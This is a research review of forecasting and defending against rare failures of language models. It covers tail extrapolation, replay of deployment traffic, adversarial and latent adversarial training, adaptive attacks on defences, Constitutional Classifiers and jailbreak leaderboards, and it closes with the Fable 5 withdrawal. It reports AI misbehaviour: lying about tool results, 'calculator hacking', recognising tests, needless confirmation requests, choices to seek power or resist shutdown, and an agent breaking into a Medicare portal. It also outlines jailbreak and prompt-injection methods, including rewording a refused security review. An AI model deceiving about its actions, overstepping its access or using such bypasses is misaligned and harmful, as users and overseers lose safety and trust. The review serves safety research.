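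The theory also doesn't guarantee that the logarithm of the tail is a straight line. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) points out that the maximum of normally distributed scores follows the Gumbel pattern too, but the logarithm of their tail keeps bending downwards. A line fitted to a small sample of such scores will overestimate the probability of higher scores.

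### How accurate were the forecasts?

The main experiment covered 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 prompts designed to extract a particular piece of information. For each of four Claude models, Jones and colleagues then used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 others.

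The experiments usually measured the probability that a model would answer with one fixed sentence, word for word. A single pass through the model gives this probability exactly, which made it practical to check many prompts. The baseline, called the log-normal method, fitted a bell curve to all the scores in the test set, so ordinary prompts influenced its forecast as much as extreme ones.

| Quantity | Average error of the tail fit, in powers of ten | Average error of the log-normal baseline |
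|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50, but 72% of the worst-query forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, or a factor of about 3,000. The method is usually informative but occasionally very wrong, and it gives no margin of error to help a developer tell which forecasts are far off. The average error was about 0.7 powers of ten lower with 1,000 test prompts than with 100.

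Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than forecasts that are too high, because they give false reassurance. The tail fit's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal baseline. The difference was greatest for behaviour frequency, where Jones and colleagues predicted how many prompts would cross a threshold that almost no test prompt had crossed. A moderate error in the estimated shape of the tail causes a very large error in that count.

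The probability of one fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 answers per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a keyword that indicated the harmful information. Their forecasts of the worst query's risk were off by 0.17 powers of ten on average, or a factor of 1.5. Using the highest risk in the test set as the forecast gave an error of 0.47, or a factor of three. Part of the improvement over the main experiment probably comes from the narrower range of risks, because a few hundred answers are too few to detect a query risk of one in a billion.

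In some of these trials, a new prompt succeeded more than half the time, although no test prompt had. The method predicted this in 75% of those trials. The figure doesn't measure false alarms, because it excludes trials in which no new prompt succeeded that often.

The method also worked without an attacker. Jones and colleagues generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. They then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which it could choose to gain power, resist being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. In the hardest cases, no system prompt in the test set had made the bad option more likely than the good one. The forecasts in these cases were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 1.9 for the baseline. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may, however, poorly predict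 how it acts as an agent.

None of these experiments extrapolated by more than about three powers of ten. Jones and colleagues argue that forecasting for billions of queries needs only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from 1,000 test prompts to ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily messages means extending the line by 6.4 powers of ten, from ten points that span only one power of ten. Small changes in those points can change the forecast substantially. In the invented example, if the worst of the 1,000 inputs had a risk of 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for 100,000 inputs would fall from 0.017 to 0.006.

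### Forecasts for unseen rewordings

Angell and colleagues avoided using the fixed sentence by forecasting from their importance-sampling estimates of query risk. They randomly assigned 30% of their 7,725 rewordings of harmful requests to a test set and tried to predict the worst case among the other 70%.

Let $F(\tau)$ be the share of test wordings with a query risk of $\tau$ or less. If new wordings are independent draws from the same population, then

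$$\Pr\Big[\max_{i\le n}q(x_i)>\tau\Big]=1-F(\tau)^n$$

For example, if 1% of the test wordings have a query risk above 0.1, a batch of 100 new wordings has a 63% chance of including at least one that does. The predictions were close to the results on the unseen wordings at different values of $\tau$.

This was an easier task than the one Jones and colleagues attempted. The unseen set was only 2.3 times the size of the test set, and the random split put versions of nearly every request in both, so the forecasts were for new wordings of familiar requests. The formula also uses the observed risks directly, without fitting a curve to the tail, so it assigns zero probability to any risk higher than the highest one in the test set. Angell and colleagues suggest that their estimates could improve the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, but they didn't test this. Combining the two would provide a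 much better measure of harm and could still forecast risks higher than any observed.

### Why extrapolation can fail in both directions

Jones and colleagues noticed that their forecasts tended to be slightly too high, and more so the further they extrapolated. Schwarzer and Niekum derived a formula for the forecast error that explains this. The method fits the logarithm of the share as a function of the score, then uses the line to forecast the score for a given share. Even when the true tail is perfectly straight, ten random scores don't fall exactly on a line. This scatter tends to make the fitted line too shallow, so the forecast scores rise too fast as the share shrinks.

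The bias is modest. With the slope in the invented example, a forecast for 100 times as many inputs as the test would typically put a true worst risk of 0.017 at about 0.044. Most developers could tolerate an overestimate of that size.

Forecasts become too low when a rare group of inputs is much riskier than the rest and the test set happens to contain none of them. If the group makes up a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs, the chance that $m$ test inputs miss it and $N$ later inputs include it is

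$$(1-\varepsilon)^m\big[1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\big]$$

If a group makes up one input in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that a test of 1,000 inputs misses it and the 100,000 inputs after release include it. The ten highest test scores then all come from ordinary inputs, and adjusting the line cannot make up for the missing ones. A concentrated fault is the extreme case, because the safe inputs all have a query risk of exactly zero and their scores give no sign of the fault.

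Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They compute the squared error of the forecast on a set of training prompts and adjust the model's weights to reduce that error. A model could become more predictable by failing more often, so they discard the part of each adjustment that would raise the risk of failure on a prompt.

They tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that had to keep a one-token password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts contained adversarial suffixes, so a test set of 44 prompts usually contained none, while the 891 prompts standing in for deployment contained about three. With passwords that the model hadn't seen in training, the squared error of the worst-case forecast fell about 60-fold, and the highest leak probability fell by about 40 powers of ten. Ordinary training against leaks reduced leaks about as much,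 but it improved the forecast less than 20-fold and changed the model's behaviour on ordinary chats far more.

On an 8B model, the forecast improved only 1.4-fold over three runs, mainly because it was better to begin with. The training prompts also included suffixes of the same kind as those in the test. The experiment is good evidence that training can make a rare group of inputs less of a problem when developers know about it, but a group that nobody has found can't contribute to the training loss.

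Schwarzer and Niekum measured properties such as reply length and text toxicity in WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The tails of the distributions had very different shapes for different properties and sample sizes, so a correction that improves the forecast for one kind of failure may make it worse for another.

### Replaying real conversations

A company that already runs a chatbot has a large sample of realistic inputs in its logs. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, described how OpenAI can use such logs to test a new model. Deployment simulation, as they call it, has five steps:

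1. Draw conversations at random from recent traffic and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Have another model grade the replies for each known kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of bad replies as the forecast.
5. After release, grade the new model's real replies in the same way and compare.

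No curve is involved. If 20 in 100,000 simulated replies contain hateful content, the forecast is 20 in 100,000.

The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations came from ChatGPT users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and the researchers removed identifying details first. The researchers excluded business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and conversations with attached files, so the rates don't cover all uses of OpenAI's models. The 20 categories of misbehaviour included sexual content, help with violence, fabricated facts and false claims about what a tool had returned.

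Replay also gives a model little reason to suspect that it is being tested, whereas models can recognise most safety tests. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts to GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from an evaluation. It classed 99% to 100% of the transcripts from standard evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

### Did replay predict the real rates?

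The strictest trial used GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues registered forecasts and hypotheses before its release in March 2026. In April, they filed new forecasts from an improved simulation. These came after the release but were also blind, because they had not yet looked at the results. The table shows some of the outcomes per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
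|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first hypothesis was that replay would forecast rates better than assuming each rate stays where it was with the previous model. The results didn't support this. Replay did better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The scoring rule gives most weight to errors in common kinds of misbehaviour, and replay's errors on fabricated facts and calculator hacking outweighed its success in predicting lying about tools.

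Replay came closer than an assumption of no change in only three of the nine categories where the real rate moved by less than a factor of 1.5, because that assumption is already close when the rate changes little. Replay came closer in eight of the 11 categories where the rate moved by more. Developers care most about large changes, so this result is better than the overall average suggests, but they don't know in advance which rates will move.

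Replay looked stronger when compared with OpenAI's older test, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, 13 rates of disallowed content changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Replay correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases (92%), and the older test did so in seven (54%).

With only 13 cases, those percentages are rough. Three of the older test's six misses were ties on extremist content, where it had found no failures in either model and so predicted no change. When small changes count too, replay was right in 20 of 27 cases and the older test in 16. Replay also estimated the rates themselves more accurately in six of nine categories. The researchers don't treat that comparison as confirmatory, because they had to correct an error in the older test's estimates after seeing the outcomes.

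### The calculator hacking miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. The replay forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast also implied a large fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate tripled.

To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. This gave them the right mix of conversations, so any remaining error had to come from differences between the simulation and the live product. For the worst forecasts, most of the error remained. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the live environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect that the software they used to generate replies differed from the version that served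 real users, and they have since fixed this. If they are right, an engineering fault caused the error, and later forecasts should show whether the fix worked.

Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the audit can discover new problems. It first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the researchers found that auditing simulated replies would have caught it before that model's release. But they ran this check in hindsight, and the behaviour was fairly common.

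Agents are harder to replay because they act on files, websites and databases that have changed since the original conversation. Giving an unreleased model live access could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict, as when OpenAI's internal agent broke into the Medicare portal. Williams and colleagues instead used a language model to simulate the tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI staff working with a coding agent. They gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from the time, past tool results and read-only access to network services. When another model compared real and simulated runs, it mistook the simulated run for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to chance. Without these aids for the simulator, the rate was 11.6%.

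Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can roughly check a company's figures by replaying public conversations. Forecasts based on 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right 64% of the time about which of two models would have the higher rate of a given misbehaviour.

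### Below the detection threshold

The third registered hypothesis was that GPT-5.4's real traffic would contain no new kind of misbehaviour above a rate of about 0.003%, or one reply in 35,000. An audit of about 700,000 conversations after release found none.

The threshold follows from the size of the sample. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would notice any new kind of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds to find. They then looked for the lowest rate $\theta$ at which the chance of missing even one of them was no more than 5%:

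$$\Pr\big[\text{Binomial}(700{,}000,\theta)<10\big]\le\frac{0.05}{10}$$

The threshold is 0.00286%, the rate at which a sample of this size contains 20 cases on average. A smaller simulation before release would raise it, to about 0.01% with 200,000 simulated replies. It would also rise if the audit sometimes overlooked a problem that appeared ten times. The one retrospective success, with calculator hacking, is weak evidence that the audit wouldn't overlook such a problem.

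A fault just under that threshold would still occur about 70,000 times a day across 2.5 billion messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of including it. They suggest using importance sampling to choose the conversations, but testers would still have to know roughly which kinds of conversation are likely to cause the failure.

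### What each method can detect

| | Extrapolation | Replay |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A test set from a stated distribution | Openings of real conversations |
| Measurement | Query risk of each input | Usually one reply per opening |
| Failures it can forecast | Ones too rare to have appeared, if risk rises smoothly towards them | Ones common enough to appear in the sample |
| New kinds of failure | Can't find them, because someone must define the behaviour first | Can find them, if they are common enough |
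| Main blind spot | A risky group missing from the test set | Anything rarer than the sample can show |
| Other sources of error | Poor stand-ins for harm; scatter in ten points | Unrealistic tools; mistakes by the grading model |

The methods have complementary strengths, and a developer could combine them by measuring the query risk of each real opening and extrapolating from the highest risks. But drawing 100 replies to each of 200,000 openings would take 20 million replies for every new model. Jones and colleagues point out that only the highest risks affect the fit, so a tester could stop sampling early from openings that look safe.

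### When users and attackers adapt

Both methods assume that future inputs will resemble past ones, but the new model itself can change how people use it. If it is better at long tasks, users will give it longer tasks. A replay can't include requests that nobody made to the old model, and the old model wrote all the earlier replies in each conversation. If a new model would gradually make a distressed user's state worse over 50 replies, the simulation would include only one of its replies. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, though their categories mostly concern single replies.

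Developers can manage ordinary drift if they keep updating the data. In OpenAI's logs, the typical change in a misbehaviour rate during one model's deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues conclude that using only the most recent traffic might have improved their forecasts. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest query risk in live traffic and refitting the line as new inputs arrive.

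Attackers are a harder problem because they look for whatever the forecast left out. Replayed traffic contains real jailbreak attempts, but people wrote them to attack the old model, and some will fail on the new one for reasons unrelated to its general safety. Suppose someone finds a prompt that works on the new model and posts it online, and 10,000 people a day copy it into ChatGPT. Its share of ChatGPT's traffic goes from zero to four in a million within days. A replay of the previous month's traffic would not have included it.

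Extrapolation can be applied to an automated attacker whose method stays fixed. Jones and colleagues used it to decide whether a red team with a set budget should generate prompts with a cheap model or a more expensive one. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that succeeded more often. When the two options differed in worst-query risk by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

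The method can't estimate the chances of an attacker who learns from each attempt. The line gives the worst result of $n$ random draws, and nobody knows how many random draws a guided suffix search is equivalent to. A developer has to run the search to estimate that attacker's chances.

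## How well do defences hold against a determined search?

In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs that broke it, let attackers search for new ones, and repeat the process. *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested how reliable this could make a model. The goal was to avoid even a single catastrophic failure in deployment.

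The experiment used a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe: a character being injured in a story. One model continued short pieces of fan fiction, and a classifier had to block any continuation in which a character was injured. Because the system could replace a blocked continuation with a new one, the researchers could make the classifier so strict that it rejected about a quarter of harmless continuations, with no measurable loss in the quality of the stories.

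Contractors first worked without any help to write stories that fooled the classifier. GPT-3 then reworded those stories. In the last round, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements. After the classifier was trained on all of these examples, the average time to find a new failure rose from 13 minutes to 26 with the tool, and from 20 minutes to 44 without it.

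The ordinary test showed no improvement from adversarial training. In about 100,000 random snippets, 2,447 of which contained injuries, the classifier missed two injuries before the training and two after it. A developer with only that test would have concluded that the training was useless, and would not have known that a contractor could find a failure in either version in under an hour.

Doubling the time needed to find a failure is a modest gain when the target is no failures. If successes come at random at a steady rate, someone using the tool for an hour would break the original classifier 99% of the time and the trained one 90% of the time. The remaining failures seemed milder. The worst of ten sampled against the original classifier described the loss of a character's only hand, while the worst of ten against the trained one only implied that someone's father had died. But when the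 researchers used the tool themselves, they got direct injuries past the trained classifier. Stories that got past the final version also got past earlier versions nearly as often, so the original classifier was probably already vulnerable to most of them.

### Training against altered internal states

People can write only so many bad inputs. Latent adversarial training does without them by altering the model's internal values directly. Let $f_\theta$ turn a request $x$ into internal values and $g_\theta$ turn those values into an answer. The program first looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes a harmful answer likely:

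$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y_{\text{harmful}}\big)$$

It then adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the model refuses despite the change:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta^*),\,y_{\text{refusal}}\big)$$

If many unrelated wordings fail because they all weaken the same refusal signal, training against the weakened signal could fix them together.

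Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, combined this with a similar method that alters the token vectors. On Llama-3-8B, GCG suffixes succeeded 0.9% of the time, compared with 3.9% after ordinary refusal training. An attack that writes the start of the model's answer succeeded 6.8% of the time, compared with 13.5%. The training took about nine times as much computation as refusal training, while an older method that generated adversarial suffixes throughout training took more than 6,500 times as much on a similar model. The researchers still found jailbreaks by hand.

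Defences based on a model's internal values have performed poorly against attackers who plan for them. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes attacks that search for inputs producing both a harmful answer and normal-looking internal values, and reports that they systematically bypass the leading defences of this kind. Researchers are still developing latent adversarial training. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) makes it more efficient for models that classify text, but leaves models that write open-ended answers for later work.

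### When the attacker adapts

Developers often test a defence on a fixed collection of old jailbreaks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead attacked each of 12 published defences with the kind of search they thought most likely to beat it. They adapted the search to the defence and gave it plenty of computation. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but under these attacks most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

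Prompt Sandwiching, for example, protects agents from prompt injection by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text, to keep the model on task. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but the adapted search succeeded more than 95% of the time. It often presented the malicious action as a step the user's request required, and repeating the request doesn't help against that. The attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign, the injection-resistant model that Claude's search algorithm later beat, rose from 2% to 96%.

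How well circuit breakers appear to work depends heavily on the attack. In Beyer and colleagues' tests, GCG succeeded on only 11% of requests to a model with this defence, even with 50 answers per request. Nasr and colleagues trained an attacker model by reinforcement learning and reached a 100% success rate. The two studies used different requests and judges, but a developer who had run only GCG would have been far too confident in the defence.

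They also ran a competition in which more than 500 human participants collectively broke every scenario in a selected set. The automated search broke 69% of the same scenarios. The comparison is uneven because it sets hundreds of people against one program, but it shows that the program's failure to break a scenario wasn't evidence of safety.

Four of the 12 defences were separate filters that screen text. Three of them let through more than 90% of the adapted attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. The attacker could see each filter's decision and also its confidence score, which outsiders usually can't see. At least three of the filters were small models. The results show that a search can find inputs that get past these defences, but not how difficult the same search would be against a large, well-trained filter that reveals only whether it blocked a message.

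### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic has published the most detailed tests of such filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained safety classifiers from a constitution, a written list of allowed and forbidden kinds of content. A list for chemical weapons might allow explanations of household chemicals and forbid instructions for purifying restricted ones. A model without refusal training wrote example requests and answers for each entry. Other programs translated them, reworded them and wrapped them in known jailbreaks, and the classifiers learned from the results and a large amount of harmless text. One classifier reads the user's request. Another scores the answer after every token and cuts it off if the score gets too high.

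Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part. It told them how the system worked and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that got answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted contained all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. In the best reports, participants mostly exploited the grading, for example by asking a milder question or drawing out a very long answer that happened to contain some of the expected terms.

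However, the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. A later version raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more compute. It blocked 95% of a set of automated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. But the red-teamers had spent their hours attacking the prototype, not this later version.

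Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, closed much of that gap. Further red-teaming had exposed two weaknesses in the older design. Attackers could scatter a request through harmless-looking text, or have the model disguise its answer so that a classifier checking the answer without the question would pass it. The new classifier therefore checks each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

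The final system first checks every exchange with a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal values. The probe adds almost no computation and passes only the most suspicious 5.5% of exchanges to a separate classifier. The table compares four designs. In it, a serious find is a method that got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

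| System | Computing cost, older design = 100 | Serious finds | Queries from red-teamers | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a better one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier (final) | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design adds much less computation than the older one. If the older design still added about 24% to the computation needed to run the model, the final one would add less than 1%. The new design contributed less to the low refusal rate, because Cunningham and colleagues' version of the older one already refused only 0.073% of traffic. On a service with a billion messages a day, a rate of 0.05% would still mean 500,000 refusals a day, and most of those messages are presumably harmless.

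The evidence that the final system is the hardest to break is weaker than it looks in the table. At the older design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious finds on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The questions and payments also changed between tests.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, no red-teamer found a method that got it to answer all eight questions. If such discoveries occur at random, that puts their rate below about one per 580 hours, or roughly 15 weeks of full-time work. This limit applies only to people like those who took part. No one in the bounty programme for the third system in the table found such a method either, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort.

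### Watching for patterns across queries

In February 2026, AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported that a fully automated search with only black-box access had found universal jailbreaks for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. A better classifier may not be enough to stop this kind of search. But the search has to send a great many queries, and the classifier flags many of them, so AISI recommends that companies look for suspicious patterns across queries as well as judging each one separately.

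If a search sets off 100,000 flags and a company closes any account after 20, the attacker needs 5,000 accounts. An ordinary user who sends 1,000 messages a month, each with a 0.05% chance of being flagged by mistake, gets one mistaken flag every two months on average. If the mistakes are independent, that user will almost never reach 20 in a month. They won't be independent for a toxicologist, whose routine questions can look suspicious, so someone should review an account before closing it.

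AISI ran its search on accounts that were exempt from bans, and it expects a standard account would probably have lost access. Both companies have since added specific countermeasures. An attacker can still spread queries over many accounts, which the company then has to link. Monitoring also has to catch the attacker during the search, because a finished jailbreak may raise no flags. If someone runs an open model on their own computer, nobody monitors their queries.

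### How long does it take to break a model?

AISI also records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. It reports that this time increased 40-fold for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on AISI's testing, Davies describes a rise from about 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months. AISI's experts still found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

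The gains don't extend to every subject. On one model, finding a jailbreak took about 5 hours for biological misuse but about 10 minutes for other kinds of harm. Davies found that a model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks, and attributes the improvement to effort and investment rather than to more capable models. A company may therefore defend well against biological misuse but have spent very little on preventing fraud.

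FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, measures the cost in money instead. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) split known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, such as role-play, false authority and encodings, and combined them automatically. They ran 1,000 random combinations and 500 chosen by an experienced red-teamer. They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 requests in one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

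| Model, July 2026 | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations | In 500 expert combinations | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if any exist |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if any exist |

The difference between the two pairs is far too large to be due to chance, and the researchers tested all four models with the same combinations. The exact costs are less certain. The $58 and $278 are total spending divided by the number of finds, and many finds are near-copies of one another. Timm and colleagues estimated that an attacker would pay $102 to $206 to get and confirm a single find for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the area. All of these figures assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

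The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology in either of the two weaker models. In the technical report, $58 is the cost of a Grok jailbreak that works in at least one area. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every area tested, which the report doesn't support.

### A campaign with 7,826 requests

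The leaderboard left out attacks that adapt to a model's replies, because they cost too much to run on that scale. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) included them. The study used an attacker model to try to get three Claude models to fulfil 7,826 harmful requests, on subjects from insults and misinformation to malware and child abuse. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classified the answer as harmful.

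The tree search, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, adapts to the target's answers. In the persuasion attack, the attacker model rewrites the request once to make it more persuasive and gets no feedback. The table shows confirmed successes as a share of attempts.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
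| Fixed disguises, such as encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |

Fixed disguises hardly worked, which agrees with Fable 5's leaderboard result. But Fable 5 gave 620 confirmed harmful answers over the whole campaign. The two studies don't contradict each other, because FAR.AI tested whether one method works on most requests about weapons or cyberattacks, while Franco counted every request that got through, whatever its subject. On cybersecurity requests, the tree search succeeded against Fable 5 only 0.6% of the time.

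Fable 5.1, the newest of the three, did worst. Franco used a newer attacker model against it than against the others, which may explain part of the difference. But a stronger attacker should have done better on every subject, and the tree search's success rate on child-safety requests instead fell from 10.2% with Fable 5 to 5.5% with Fable 5.1. The update seems to have improved some defences and weakened others. The ranking of Fable 5.1 below Opus 4.8 also depends on how many judges must agree, since it reverses if two votes out of five are enough to count an attack as successful. Fable 5 ranks best under every voting rule.

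Franco argues that much of Fable 5's advantage in the tree search comes from not answering. Across both attacks, Fable 5 returned text for 56% of the prompts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts that each model answered, the tree search succeeded about equally often, at 9.7% and 10.1%. This comparison is useful for understanding the models, but an attacker who gets an empty reply has still failed, and the safeguards may be causing the empty replies. The persuasion result holds whether or not empty replies are counted. Persuasion succeeded on 0.7% of the prompts that Fable 5 answered and 9.5% of those that Fable 5.1 answered.

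These rates don't include any extra filters and monitoring that a finished product may have, and they don't apply to ordinary users.

### What it means that a model "held"

None of 1,500 combinations passed FAR.AI's test against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By the rule for clean tests, finding none among 1,000 random combinations means that universal jailbreaks probably make up less than 0.3% of the pool. But the pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so roughly 300,000 universal jailbreaks could remain, and new building blocks could add more.

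The 75% bar also excludes partial successes. A method that works on half of all requests about explosives would be a serious problem, but the leaderboard would record it as a zero. Methods that work on more than 75% of requests could be excluded too, because FAR.AI's automatic judges missed about 24% of the harmful answers that people had identified. If they missed the same share for every method, a jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would score about 69%. These errors probably matter less for the strongest models, since a hand check of 200 random answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 found no missed jailbreaks.

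The $14,000 figure is a minimum for someone who draws combinations at random from this pool, and someone with a different method might pay much less. Where Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreaks, they calculated the cost as if the pool held about as many as that result still allowed. They give the same figure for every model and area without a find, including biology for Grok and Gemini, so it mostly reflects the size of the test. Fable 5 also had one known earlier failure of another kind. According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, the US government restricted the model in June because of a cybersecurity jailbreak, and FAR.AI tested it only after Anthropic had dealt with the problem and restored access.

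A model can become harder to break without having fewer bad inputs. The expected effort to reach a first success is $c/s$. Closing accounts raises the effort per try, $c$, and hiding a classifier's confidence score lowers the chance that a try succeeds, $s$, but neither removes any bad inputs. Training may remove many bad inputs, or only those that the current search finds easily. A 40-fold rise in the time AISI needs is compatible with any of these.

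Defences that make these inputs harder to find are still worth having, because many attackers have little money, skill or patience. But the difficulty can drop suddenly when someone invents a better search method. AISI spent months developing its method, and a researcher at a leading company took several weeks to reproduce it with AISI's help. Most attackers couldn't do that today. Once somebody has written the software, though, anyone who gets a copy needs only the money to run it.

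## How serious is a single input that defeats the safeguards?

In June 2026, two of Anthropic's models went offline for every customer because of a single reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how dangerous the bypass was and had no shared scale for judging it.

### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards, including classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anyone who could fully bypass Fable 5's safeguards would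 therefore have something close to Mythos 5.

On the evening of June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order cited national security authorities but gave no details of the concern. Anthropic understood from verbal evidence that officials believed they knew of a jailbreak. This account of the government's reasons may be incomplete because it comes from the company subject to the order.

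The concern came from a report by researchers at Amazon. Willison (2026) quotes a description of their work by Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, a security company. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws, added new code with planted flaws, and asked Fable 5 for a security review, which it refused. They then asked for ordinary repairs instead and, in several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that tested the repairs. As in the rewording experiments, describing the task differently was enough to get past a refusal.

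Anthropic argued that this was a narrow bypass. It exposed a few simple flaws, whereas a universal jailbreak would allow a wide range of attacks, and no tester had found one for Fable 5. Anthropic also expected somebody to find a universal jailbreak eventually, and said perfect resistance was probably impossible for any developer. It argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no company could release a new one.

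Anthropic also argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. It found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, also spotted these flaws. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but all eight other models Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

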